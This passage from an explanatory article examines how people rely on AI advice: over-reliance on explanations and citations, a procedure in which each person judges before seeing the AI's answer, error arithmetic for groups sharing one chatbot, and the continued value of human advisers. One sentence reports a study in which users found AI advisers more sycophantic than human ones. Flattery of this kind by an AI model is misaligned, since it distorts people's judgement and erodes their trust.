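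This contrasts with the panels that Tsuchiya and Baba tested, where dissent clearly reduced reliance on the majority. Their participants read each adviser's reasons, which may have made the disagreement easier to understand. But explanations don't reliably help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier work in which showing people what each model had based its answer on could make them rely too much on the AI.

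Links to sources let users depend less on one adviser, but few people open them. An unchecked citation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as it apparently did for the physicians.

### Judging first and keeping human advisers

The manager can protect her own judgement by writing it down before she asks the chatbot. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure based on this idea. A person and an AI each make a yes-or-no judgement without seeing the other's. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice decides.

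If everyone's errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability:

accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

Here h is each person's accuracy and a is the AI's. The terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the other person must also be right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure is right about 83% of the time and needs the other person in 38% of cases.

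Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to records of over 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnoses and the detection of fake videos. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The table shows how often each arrangement reached the right answer when the AI contradicted the first person.

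| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person decides after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% |
| Another person decides without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers, which helped them when the AI was wrong but hurt them when it was right. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements. It did worse when the AI was wrong, partly because people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI.

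The procedure also takes more labor, since it needed another person in 22% to 49% of cases. Its advantage depends on people having some skill. When people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, they did little better than chance, and the procedure did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons. Berger and colleagues also combined existing records instead of having people follow the procedure. Because the procedure brings in another person, its advantage doesn't show how much one person gains just from answering before seeing the advice. The 34% figure suggests that someone who answers first may cling to that answer.

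Groups have a further reason to collect judgements first. In the example of the trade association, the squared error of 100 managers' average estimate rose from 10.9 to about 22 when they all used the same chatbot. If the managers send in their estimates before asking the chatbot, the association can count the chatbot once instead of 100 times. With a typical chatbot error of 7.5 million euros, unrelated to the managers' errors, and a weight of one-sixth:

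squared error = (5/6)² × 10.9 + (1/6)² × 7.5² ≈ 9.1

The average is now more accurate than it was without AI, and each manager can still use the chatbot's advice for her own decision. This takes little effort, but the association has to trust that nobody has asked the chatbot early. A manager should likewise ask her sales director and accountant for their views before they consult the chatbot, or she may hear the same advice three times.

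She may need to make a deliberate effort to keep asking people for advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but also more sycophantic. The AI advisers shared more facts and gave reasons for their recommendations more often. A colleague may seem like a worse adviser and will usually take longer to answer.

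But a much less accurate person can still be as useful as another chatbot. Suppose two chatbots each have a typical error of 10 million euros and their errors correlate at 0.8. Averaging their estimates reduces the squared error from 100 to 90. Now suppose the manager's friend in Kraków has a typical error of 30 million, but his errors are unrelated to the chatbots'. If she gives his estimate a weight of 10% and one chatbot's estimate 90%, the squared error also falls to 90 (0.9² × 100 + 0.1² × 900 = 90). This calculation covers only his estimate of the market. If he also tells her that bakeries lease their ovens, she may realise that she has been estimating the wrong thing.
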